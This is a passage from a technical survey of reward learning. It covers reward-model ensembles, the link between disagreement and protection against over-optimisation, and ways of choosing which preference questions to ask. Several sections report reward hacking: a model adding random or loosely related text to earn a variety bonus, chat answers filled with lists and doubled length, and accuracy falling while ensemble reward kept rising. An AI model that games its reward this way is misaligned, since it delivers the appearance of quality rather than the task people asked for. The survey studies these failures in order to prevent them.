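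Shitanda and colleagues also limit how far followers may stray from the leader. The leader learns from the followers' data by reweighting each sample according to how likely the leader was to take that action. If one of 100 samples has a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 1, the data are worth only about 8.5 equally weighted samples. With this limit, the leader learned faster and got better final results than under an earlier method that let followers stray.

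### Why the evidence has to limit disagreement

In the robot example, the only evidence is that the person prefers A to C. If the first member is H1, which ranks the destinations A > B > C, the second can reverse A and B (as in H4) or B and C (as in H3). Reversing both pairs would put C above A and contradict the person's preference.

If $\lambda$ is large enough, a member that contradicts the person's comparisons can score better than members that fit them. Let the fit loss be the share of the person's comparisons that a member gets wrong, and let $d$ be the share of the other two pairs on which it differs from H1. H3 and H4 then score $-\lambda/2$, and the full reversal, with values of (0, 2, 10), scores $1-\lambda$. Lower is better, so the full reversal beats H3 and H4 once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.

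Leaving ties aside, only three rankings put A above C, so a fourth member has to repeat one of them or contradict the evidence. A strong diversity term pushes it towards contradiction. If the ensemble contains H1, H3, H4 and the full reversal, the lowest value of every destination is 0, and a cautious robot can't tell that A is better than C, which is the one thing the person told it.

A fixed limit on the fit loss is safer than trading fit off against disagreement, because no amount of disagreement can then make up for a bad fit. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar approach to getting varied solutions from a single language model. It caps the diversity bonus and gives it only to correct solutions.

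The check on fit also has to cover whatever the diversity term measures. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model rewarded for correct final answers and for variety learned to solve a maths problem and then add random text. When the variety bonus also depended on similarity to the question, the model added superficially related text instead. It stopped doing this when a reward model judged the whole response. A reward hypothesis can similarly fit every comparison people have made and vary freely everywhere else.

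### A constant for each prompt

Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that such data fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+C(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer. The constant cancels in every comparison, so each member of an ensemble may learn a different constant. If one member scores three answers 2, 1 and 0, and another scores them 12, 11 and 10, the variance between the members is 25 for every answer, although they agree about which is best.

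The constant, like a potential at the starting state, doesn't affect the choice if we average the members' scores, but it can change which answer has the highest minimum score.

Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$, where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers. This pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, which gives the members a shared convention for where zero lies. Subtracting each member's average score over the candidate answers would also remove the constant. Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that converting every member to a common overall scale is not enough, because offsets for individual prompts can remain and inflate the measured disagreement.

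Another option is to measure disagreement on preference probabilities, where the constant has already cancelled. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses the variance of these probabilities to search for an ensemble's mistakes. One language model writes an answer that is meant to leave little room for disagreement. A second model is given that answer and writes an alternative that makes the ensemble disagree as much as possible. This method searches for inputs instead of using a fixed unlabelled set, but the probabilities still depend on the scale of each member's rewards.

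### Which of n answers wins

Choosing the best of $n$ answers is a simple policy, so we can compare reward models by how often they pick the same answer. Eisenstein and colleagues did this in 2023. They pretrained five language models on general text, each with a different random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model on human preferences five times, again with different seeds. The resulting 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data but often picked different answers. The table shows how often two of the largest models agreed on the best summary of a forum post.

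| Number of summaries | Same pretraining | Different pretraining | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Changing only the fine-tuning seed leaves the members more alike, because they share whatever the original model learned.

The same experiment also measured how much score is lost by choosing with a different model, which the agreement rate doesn't measure. With 64 summaries, a model's top choice scored 2.88 on average under that model and 2.35 under models with different pretraining, while a random summary scored 0.67. Two models with different pretraining pick different summaries 74% of the time, but using the wrong model loses only about 24% of the possible gain over a random summary. For models with the same pretraining, the loss is about 11%. Many of the disagreements are between summaries that both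 models rate highly.

Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that need less, including several output heads on a shared model, LoRA ensembles, and averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. The averaged model gives a single score, so there is no disagreement to measure.

### Does disagreement predict protection?

In the 2023 experiments, the ensembles that disagreed more also protected better against over-optimisation. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the original policy. With 64 candidates, the summary chosen by an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining won 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. During reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was also rarest with ensembles whose members differed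 in pretraining.

Reward hacking did not go away, however. After training against a diverse ensemble, about half of a chat model's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the members rewarded these features, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem.

Afrin and Shihab's theory shows how much disagreement can reveal. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, and differences in their offsets have been removed. Then

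$$\text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

$$\text{error variance of the average}=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

The judges' disagreement and the error in their average add up to $\sigma^2$, so if their individual errors stay the same size, more disagreement means less error in the average. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, disagreement is $0.4\sigma^2$ and the remaining error is $0.6\sigma^2$. With independent errors, disagreement is $0.8\sigma^2$ and the remaining error is $0.2\sigma^2$.

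A diversity term can break this relationship by making every member worse. Adding an independent error of variance 1 to each of five judges raises their disagreement by 0.8, but it also raises the error of their average by 0.2. The ensemble would be more diverse but give less protection, which is another reason to hold the fit fixed.

Adding judges doesn't help much when their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 5 judges to 20 lowers the remaining error only from 0.6 to 0.525. Stronger optimisation also makes that error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper bound on how much the winning answer's score can overstate its quality. The part of the bound that depends on this error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it is about 1.7 times as large for 64 candidates as for 4.

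They also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives long answers two extra points, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were two points better. Detecting the error requires an independent measure of quality.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on maths problems, using as the reward the average judgement of four models from different families, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

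Formenti and colleagues got more encouraging results in small experiments where a synthetic judge supplied the true preferences. In these experiments, disagreement between ensemble members was an informative sign of error. Their search for disagreement also produced more comparisons on which the members disagreed strongly and their average ranked the wrong answer higher. They warn that members can still agree on a wrong preference, and the search won't find those cases.

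Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, track whether diversity helps to get answers right. They study self-rewarding, in which a model treats its own most common answer to a question as correct and learns from that. A confident mistake then reinforces itself. Their remedy trains two policies that pool their answers, and they measure diversity by the gain

$$\text{accuracy of the pooled majority}-\text{average accuracy of the individual policies}$$

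This gain is larger when the two policies train on different questions than when they share the answers to every question. The full method averaged 37.5% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for the best earlier self-rewarding method and 38.9% for training with known answers. Removing the ensemble lowered accuracy markedly. But the method also changes how it scores and selects answers, so its lead over earlier methods can't all be due to diversity.

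Unlike plain disagreement, this gain doesn't increase when members make random errors. Computing it, however, requires the correct answers, so it can be used to audit an ensemble but not to train one when those answers are unknown. The evidence suggests that differences in behaviour help against errors that only some members make. The amount of disagreement is a poor indicator of the errors they share.

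### From varied rewards to varied behaviour

Even a diverse ensemble usually produces a single behaviour, because the agent maximises the average score. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* changes the objective so that the policy itself reflects the uncertainty. It draws a reward function $R$ from a distribution $\rho$, draws $n$ answers from the policy, and counts only the best answer:

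$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\max_i R(Y_i)\Big]$$

Suppose A is closed, and the robot assigns 80% probability to a reward function that gives 1 for B and 0 for C, and 20% to one that gives 1 for C and 0 for B. A robot that always goes to B scores 0.8. With two trips, going to B with 80% probability each time scores 0.84, the best possible score. With five trips, the best policy goes to B about 59% of the time, because the robot can try C more often and still be likely to reach B at least once.

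The objective suits a user who can look at several answers and keep the best one. For a robot that makes a single trip, the 80:20 policy is right only 68% of the time, and always going to B is better.

In one experiment, a language model learned to solve maths problems from eight judges, each of which accepted a single answer. Six, three or only one of the eight accepted the correct answer, and the model wasn't told which. The method withstood wrong judges better than ordinary training did, and better than training on the judges' lowest score or on their average score minus the standard deviation. But if all eight judges accept the same wrong answer, the distribution contains only that behaviour, and the model will learn it.

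Duplicate hypotheses don't add variety under this method. If two reward functions both give a reward of 1 for B and 0 for everything else, they affect the policy as a single hypothesis with their combined probability would. However, the formulas for the best policy assume rewards of 0 or 1. If H1 and H2 kept their original units, H2's larger numbers would again give it more influence over what the robot does.

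## Choosing questions that settle what the agent will do

Only answers from people can rule out reward hypotheses, however varied the set is. A learner picks its next question with an acquisition function, which scores each question it could ask. For comparisons, the usual score is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward parameters. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) calls information gain standard and uses it with every competing method in its main simulations. But an answer can greatly reduce uncertainty about the parameters without giving any information about what the agent should do.

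### Information gain about parameters

For a question $q$ with answer $y$, parameters $w$ and earlier data $\mathcal D$, information gain is

$$I(y;w\mid q,\mathcal D)=H(y\mid q,\mathcal D)-\mathbb E_{w}\big[H(y\mid q,w)\big]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true parameters, because people's answers are noisy. The difference is large when plausible hypotheses predict different answers with little noise.

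After the ten trips to A in the earlier example, H2 had a probability of 60%, and H1 and H3 had 20% each. If the person answers by the Bradley–Terry model, asking "B or C?" gains 0.72 bits, "A or C?" 0.06 bits and "A or B?" 0.03 bits. The learner therefore asks "B or C?" first, which is the useful question. If the person says B, H3 drops out, and the remaining doubt doesn't affect the robot's choices. But "A or B?" still gains 0.03 bits, because H2 predicts fewer mistakes than H1. A learner that chooses questions by information gain will keep asking it to find out whether A is worth 10 or 20.

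With more parameters, the waste can start earlier. In the lift-and-ramp example, many trips to A eventually settle the sum of the two weights. Asking the person to compare a building that has only a lift with one that has only a ramp then gains about 0.2 bits, far more than another question about A and B would, even if the robot will never encounter either kind of building.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out a related problem. Uncertainty about a parameter adds as much to the entropy when the parameter affects only a few of the trajectories an agent might take as when it affects nearly all of them.

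### Asking where a mistake would cost most

Wilde and colleagues give a score to each pair of hypotheses:

$$P(w_i\mid\mathcal D)\,P(w_j\mid\mathcal D)\,\big[r(w_i,w_j)+r(w_j,w_i)\big]$$

Here $r(w_i,w_j)$ is the loss under $w_j$ from following the path that is optimal for $w_i$. It is either the cost ratio described earlier or, in tasks with rewards, the shortfall as a share of the best return. The learner finds the pair with the highest score, shows the person the two optimal paths and asks which is better. Either answer is evidence against a hypothesis that could have led to a large loss.

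With A closed and the same probabilities as before, the pair H2 and H3 has the highest score, $0.6\times0.2\times2=0.24$, so the robot asks about B and C. Once the person says B, only H1 and H2 remain plausible. They have no regret between them, so the robot can stop.

The score's weakness is that it multiplies the probabilities of single hypotheses instead of whole equivalence classes. If ten equivalent copies shared the 80% that H1 and H2 have between them, the best score would fall to 0.03, although the robot would be just as unsure about B and C. Adding up the probabilities within each class first would avoid this.

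In 2020, Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with information gain on three simulated tasks, with 200 runs of ten questions for each. In two of the tasks, a car drives near another car, and the driving is described by four features in one and by a longer list in the other. In the third, a mobile robot crosses a building with 18 areas that its user wants it to use or avoid.

| Task | Error of the learned path | Chance of a correct answer, maximum regret | Chance of a correct answer, information gain |
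|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | About equal | 94% | 84% |
| Driving, more features | Maximum regret nearly converged in three quarters of runs by question 8; information gain made little progress after question 6 | 96% | 92% |
| Mobile robot | Maximum regret converged in nearly all runs by question 5; information gain still had a mean error of about 0.15 at question 8 | 99% | 99% |

In the simplest task, choosing questions by information gain recovered the weights more accurately than choosing them by maximum regret, but it did not make the car drive better. With the mobile robot, both rules recovered the weights equally badly, and only maximum regret found good paths quickly. Its questions were also easier to answer, because two paths with high regret between them usually differ a lot in cost.

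In the same study, Wilde and colleagues tested whether errors in one situation predict errors in others. They generated 200 estimates of the weights for each of 40 simulated users, then moved the other car to five new starting positions. Path error in the new situations had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the original situation, but only 0.28 with error in the weights. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. For the mobile robot, neither error predicted errors in new situations, because each weight concerned one area and a new route could cross areas that the old one had not. A small error in behaviour is therefore good evidence about new situations only if the same features matter there.

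### Separating two candidate policies

Maximum regret can only compare whole paths that are optimal for some hypothesis. Lindner and colleagues' Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) also works with ratings and comparisons of short clips. In their example, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes are unknown. Two policies might be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn. IDRL needs two ratings, whereas a learner that estimates the value of every item needs four.

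The method first finds the two candidate policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, as described earlier. It then chooses the question that reveals most about that difference:

$$q^*\in\arg\max_{q}\;I\big(\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2);\,y\mid q,\mathcal D\big)$$

For Gaussian reward models, this is the question that leaves the smallest variance in the difference.

The candidate policies come from Thompson sampling. The learner repeatedly draws a reward function from the posterior and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. This rules out some questions that the formula alone would not. Once the person has said that B is better than C, the size of B's advantage is still uncertain (8 under H1, 16 under H2), so the formula alone would still assign value to more questions about it. But C is no longer optimal under any plausible draw, so it is no longer a candidate.

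The clearest gains came in 2021, when Lindner and colleagues ran tests on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated 20 clips of movement, and the researchers then measured the regret of a policy trained on the reward learned from those ratings.

| How the learner chose clips | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant |
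|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, new candidate policies after every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain did no better here than choosing them at random. It spread the questions over the whole corridor, while IDRL began with clips near the start and moved to clips farther along as the learned policy started to travel. In the swimmer task, IDRL's reward model was not clearly more accurate overall, but its policy was far better.

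IDRL took about 40 hours of computation per run, compared with two or three for the other methods. Computing the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but it also removed most of IDRL's advantage.

In the simple driving task, however, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain. Lindner and colleagues also built a version for neural networks and tested it on eight standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 1,400 simulated comparisons. It learned faster on average, but results varied by task. It was clearly better in some (such as Hopper), about equal in others (Walker2d) and worse than random choice in a few (HalfCheetah). Some of the average gain came from having better clips to ask about, because IDRL could also use clips from its candidate policies.

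Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts reward learning with supervised learning. The agent needs a good policy, not a close approximation of the true reward, so choosing questions is more like searching for the maximum of an unknown function than like ordinary active learning.

### Asking about second-best options

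The same aim makes IDRL vulnerable to a change of environment. While A is open, H1, H2 and H3 all send the robot there, so after the ten trips IDRL has no more questions to select, although the choice between B and C is unsettled. Maximum regret fails in the same way if it uses only the training environment. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL might not be best for learning a reward that generalises, and suggest seeking good policies over a distribution of environments. Although wasteful, information gain selects questions about B and C while A is still open.

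Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) take advantage of this in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Their example is a program that buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. The best training flight is direct and costs $7. Alice adjusts the reward function until the program buys it, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Asking her again for the best behaviour would not help, because the program already behaves as she wants.

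Their learner offers Alice a small set of reward functions and asks which leads to the best behaviour. It might offer two that both ignore stopovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but if she chooses the daytime flight, the learner can infer that she would pay more than $2 extra to avoid flying overnight. The learner selects the set by information gain about the true reward.

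In simulations with flights and gridworlds, Mindermann and colleagues measured regret in test environments that the learner had never seen. After as few as five questions, even asking the designer to choose from small random sets of reward functions gave lower regret than letting the designer pick from every available one. Sets chosen by information gain did substantially better than random sets. So when the future environment is unknown, information about parameters can be more useful than information about the best policy in training.

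### Choosing the measure first

Ellis and colleagues let the designer say what kind of similarity matters. The designer supplies a function $f(R_w,R_{w'})$ that is high when two reward functions count as alike, and the learner looks for the question that will make its remaining hypotheses most alike:

$$\max_q\;\mathbb E_{y}\;\mathbb E_{w,w'\sim P(\cdot\mid\mathcal D,q,y)}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]$$

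Nobody knows the true reward function, so one of the two draws from the posterior stands in for it.

Computed directly, this would require a new posterior for every possible answer to every possible question. Bayes' rule removes the need:

$$P(w\mid\mathcal D,q,y)=\frac{P(w\mid\mathcal D)\,P(y\mid q,w)}{P(y\mid q,\mathcal D)}$$

Using it for both draws puts $P(y\mid q,\mathcal D)$ in the denominator twice. The average over answers multiplies by it once, so one copy remains, and we can write that copy as an average too:

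$$\max_q\sum_y\frac{\mathbb E_{w,w'}\big[P(y\mid q,w)\,P(y\mid q,w')\,f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]}{\mathbb E_{w''}\big[P(y\mid q,w'')\big]}$$

All of these averages are over the current posterior, so one set of samples is enough to score every question. Unlike maximum regret and IDRL, the method needs an optimal policy for each hypothesis only if computing $f$ requires one.

Information gain is a special case. Replace $f$ with $\log P(w\mid\mathcal D,q,y)$, the log probability of one draw once the answer is in. The other draw, $w'$, then appears only in $P(y\mid q,w')$, whose average cancels the denominator. What remains is

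$$\sum_y\mathbb E_w\big[P(y\mid q,w)\log P(w\mid\mathcal D,q,y)\big]$$

which is minus the expected entropy after the answer. The entropy before the answer is the same for every question, so the question that maximises this expression also maximises information gain. The substitution bends the definition a little, since this $f$ depends on the data and doesn't compare two reward functions at all. That is exactly what is wrong with information gain if behaviour is the goal.

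We can compare the two criteria on the robot by setting $f$ to the negative of the EPIC distance. Two hypotheses drawn after the ten trips are 0.242 apart on average.

| Question | Information gain in bits | Expected EPIC distance after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.03 | 0.240 |
| A or C? | 0.06 | 0.218 |
| B or C? | 0.72 | Below 0.001 |

Both criteria select "B or C?" first. If the person answers B, the distance is practically zero and no further question can lower it, but the information gain criterion still selects "A or B?" next.

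Some choices of $f$ treat H1 and H2 as different. Ellis and colleagues most often tested variants that use the ρ-projection or the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is high when one reward function assigns high probability to the other's preferred answers. Both measures depend on the scale of the rewards, so a learner using either could still ask questions about whether to double the rewards.

They tested the method on rewards that the learner had to transfer from one domain to another:

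- In a synthetic task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the target domain. Both variants beat information gain on both measures, and each did best on its own measure.
- A simulated robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. The questions showed one model of arm and the learned reward was for another. The log-likelihood, EPIC and ρ-projection variants all beat information gain.
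- In a language task, the learner asked about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary advice, and the test was on comments from a philosophy forum. The reward combined 11 features, such as readability and sentiment. Both variants again beat information gain, but the log-likelihood variant ended up ahead of the ρ-projection variant even on the ρ-projection measure.

The last result goes against the advice to choose questions using the measure one cares about, although the variant that followed this advice was ahead early on. Ellis and colleagues suspect that the cause is the greedy search, which picks each question as if it were the last, but they also acknowledge that some measures may suit some domains better.

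These experiments also don't separate two possible causes of the variants' advantage. The variants computed $f$ on examples from the target domain, which information gain never used, so they could have done better because they focused on behaviour, because they had information about where the reward would be used, or both.

### Demonstrations, and a learner stuck in jail

Bajgar and colleagues ask for demonstrations instead of comparisons. The learner chooses a starting state, and the expert acts from there. The aim is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), which means that its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Their acquisition function, PAC-EIG (the last three letters stand for expected information gain), works as follows:

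1. In each state, take the action that is most likely to be optimal. These actions make up the learner's current policy.
2. Under each sampled hypothesis, compare that action with every alternative. Label the immediate regret as zero, as less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, or as at least that much.
3. Ask for a demonstration $\tau$ from the state $s_0$ that maximises $I(\tau;E\mid s_0,\mathcal D)$, where $E$ is the whole table of labels.

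The labels depend only on whether the current policy is making a mistake and whether the mistake is large. Doubling the rewards can still turn a small mistake into a large one, because $\varepsilon$ is in units of reward.

Bajgar and colleagues prove that as long as no policy meets the PAC condition, some state offers an information gain of at least

$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}{4\,|\mathcal A|^2(|\mathcal A|-1)^3\,|\mathcal S|}$$

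where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks better actions. The table of labels holds a finite amount of information, so the learner must reach the condition eventually. "Eventually" can be a long time. With 100 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=4$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the theorem allows about 20 billion demonstrations. Its value is in ruling out a learner that gets stuck for ever.

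Action entropy, a rule from 2023, selects demonstrations where the expert's next actions are hardest to predict, but it can get stuck on states that reveal nothing about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a gridworld with a known goal, three types of obstacle with unknown penalties, and a "jail" state that the agent can't leave. All actions in jail are equally good, so a noisily rational expert picks among them at random. Action entropy there is at its maximum, and no demonstration can reduce it. The rule therefore selected the jail every time and the learner learned nothing, while PAC-EIG and information gain about the reward both found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 random versions of the world.

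Information gain avoids the jail because it subtracts the uncertainty due to randomness in the expert's choices. When four actions are equally likely, the learner has 2 bits of uncertainty about which one the expert will take. It would have the same 2 bits if it knew the reward, so the gain is zero.

Even a learner that uses regret to choose its questions can ask about the wrong state. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row. In the first, one action wins 2 and the other loses 2, and in the second, one wins 10 and the other loses 10. The learner doesn't know which action is which, and the agent may start at either choice with equal probability. With a discount of 0.9, a learner that asks about the state where total regret might be highest picks the first choice, because the regret from a mistake there can be added to the regret from a later one. Asking about the first choice lowers the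 expected regret only from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about the second would lower it to 1. PAC-EIG uses immediate regret because it attributes each loss to the choice that causes it.

The benefit of focusing on regret depended on where the agent could start. One version of PAC-EIG multiplies each immediate regret by how often the current policy visits the state. In a ten-by-ten grid with a random reward in every square and only two possible starting squares, this version reached zero regret by the 50th question, well ahead of the alternatives, while the plain version did about as well as information gain about the reward. In an eight-by-eight grid where the agent could start anywhere, information gain about the reward, information gain about regret, and the value-at-risk rule of Brown, Cui and Niekum gave nearly the same results on both measures. An agent that may start in any square needs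 to know the right action in all of them, so most of what it could learn is relevant.

### When the two kinds of criterion disagree

In these experiments, parameter-based and behaviour-based criteria choose similar questions when there are few parameters and nearly all of them affect what the agent does, as in the four-feature driving task and the grid with starting squares everywhere. They choose different questions when most of the reward function concerns places the agent won't go or choices it won't face, as with the 18 areas, the corridor and the grid with two starting squares.

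An improvement can also look much larger when measured by error in the reward than by what the agent does. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) presents an early version of *CRED*, a method from the University of Colorado Boulder that designs new environments for its questions. With ten simulated users, the method reduced the error in reward by 84% in a gridworld and by 97% on street maps, compared with the best alternative. The share of correct actions rose by only 5 and 1 percentage points, respectively. On the street maps, that share was already about 90% before the first question, because the rewards strongly favoured reaching the goal.

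The full version, in *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), combines the two approaches. It draws reward weights from the posterior, keeps a varied subset, computes the best trajectory for each, and picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain about the weights. An outer search repeats this in different environments, for instance with gravel in place of grass, and keeps the most informative environment.

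The step that picks a varied subset still measures distance between parameters, because it uses the angle between weight vectors. In the robot example, the angle between H1 and H2 is zero, as it should be. But the angle between H1 and H3 is much wider than the angle between H1 and H4, so a learner that kept only two of these would keep H1 and H3, even though the robot goes to A under both while A is open. The search over environments can fix this by closing A.

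### Reward networks and language models

Exact posteriors are rarely available for neural networks, so *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) keeps a belief over only a few directions in weight space. It trains the network on some initial comparisons, finds the main directions in which the weights moved, and updates a Gaussian distribution over those directions after each answer. Tracking uncertainty this way takes little compute, but the directions in which training moved the weights may not be those that affect the agent's choices.

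*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an ensemble of three reward networks. It favours clips from trajectories that the current policy would be likely to produce. It discards any pair for which all the networks rank the same clip higher, ranks the rest by the gap between the networks' highest and lowest predicted probabilities of preference, and uses clustering to remove near-duplicates. Discarding unanimous pairs is a simple way to ignore scale. With H1, H2 and H3 as the ensemble, *DUO* would discard the pair A and B, because all three rank A higher.

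With simulated teachers, *DUO* beat most of five earlier methods on seven control tasks, though one earlier method did slightly better on a running task and all the methods reached about the same final success rate at opening a door. McKinney and colleagues found that new agents can fail when trained on rewards learned from clips taken mainly from the current policy. The *DUO* tests couldn't detect this problem because each reward model was used only with the agent that trained alongside it.

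Researchers disagree about which pairs of language model answers to show people. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs with nearly equal rewards, which it treats as the most ambiguous, and proves a bound on how many labels this requires. Two of the selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead choose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. The *ActiveUltraFeedback* pipeline matched or beat the results of fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels.

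Choosing near-ties helps to fit the reward model, whereas choosing large gaps gives clear examples of good and bad answers for fine-tuning. How much the learner gains from an apparent tie depends on why the pair looks tied. If the learner knows that the two answers are equally good, it expects a 50:50 reply and learns nothing from it. If it knows that one answer is better by 8 but has no idea which, it also expects a 50:50 reply, but gains almost a full bit from it. If the gap is only 0.01 either way, the learner gains almost nothing, and a wrong guess about which answer is better would hardly matter.

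Careful selection may not help much when the candidates are already good. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a rule that selects prompts where the model is uncertain, then filters pairs by their difference in reward. With the same number of labels, the rule had little advantage over random choice. A plausible reason is that a strong pretrained model already produces varied and relevant answers, so a random pair is usually informative.

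### Questions put to real people

The main results for maximum regret, IDRL, the method of Ellis and colleagues, and PAC-EIG all come from simulated answers. The simulated person usually follows the Bradley–Terry model or something close to it, and never gets tired, misunderstands a question or overlooks half of a video. This probably makes every method look better than it would with real people, but not necessarily by the same amount. Information gain tends to lead to harder questions than maximum regret, so careless answers might hurt it more.

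Feng and colleagues had one real person, who already knew the task, answer 150 questions for each of two methods, *DUO* and an earlier one. The goal was for a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and wave its right hind leg. In ten trials after training, the robot succeeded every time with *DUO* but hardly stood up with the earlier method. This shows that *DUO* can work with human answers, but one person is too few to estimate how much better it is.

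Tung and colleagues tested *CRED* in simulations and a user study. They report that it learned rewards more accurately than existing methods, and from fewer answers. Participants also reported less mental effort with *CRED* and preferred it to the alternatives.

People may also need to know what a question is about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 participants guide a real robot arm carrying a mug across a table, with instructions to keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from a laptop and people. A feature that someone attends to varies much less across demonstrations than one they neglect, so a robot can look for features that earlier demonstrations left unclear. The robot asked for three more demonstrations either with no guidance, after showing what it had learned so far, or after naming the feature it was unsure about.

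The learned reward's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved only when the robot named the feature, rising by 0.021 on average. It fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when participants had watched the robot's own attempt. These changes are small, and the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance. Still, watching the robot make a mistake was evidently not enough for people to work out what it needed to learn.

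The same team (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) then applied the idea to comparisons in *Asking Smarter Questions*. They correct the posterior before the first question. They keep what the robot learned from the demonstrations about well-taught features, flatten the distribution for unclear ones, and push the weights of those a language model classifies as irrelevant towards zero. The robot then uses ordinary information gain to select trajectories that differ in the unclear features, and asks the person to focus on those features.

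In simulation, the corrected prior beat the standard method by up to 30.8% with few questions. In a user study, the prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and worked better together. The method relies on the language model's diagnosis. If the model wrongly classifies a feature as irrelevant, the learner starts out nearly certain that the feature's weight is zero and is unlikely to ask about it.

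A feature can be correctly diagnosed as unclear even when clarifying it would barely change the robot's behaviour. In the earlier study's simulations, demonstrators who ignored the mug's height above the table still produced trajectories that scored well, because attending to the other three features happened to keep the mug low. The demonstrations left the height feature unclear, but asking about it would have changed the robot's behaviour little.
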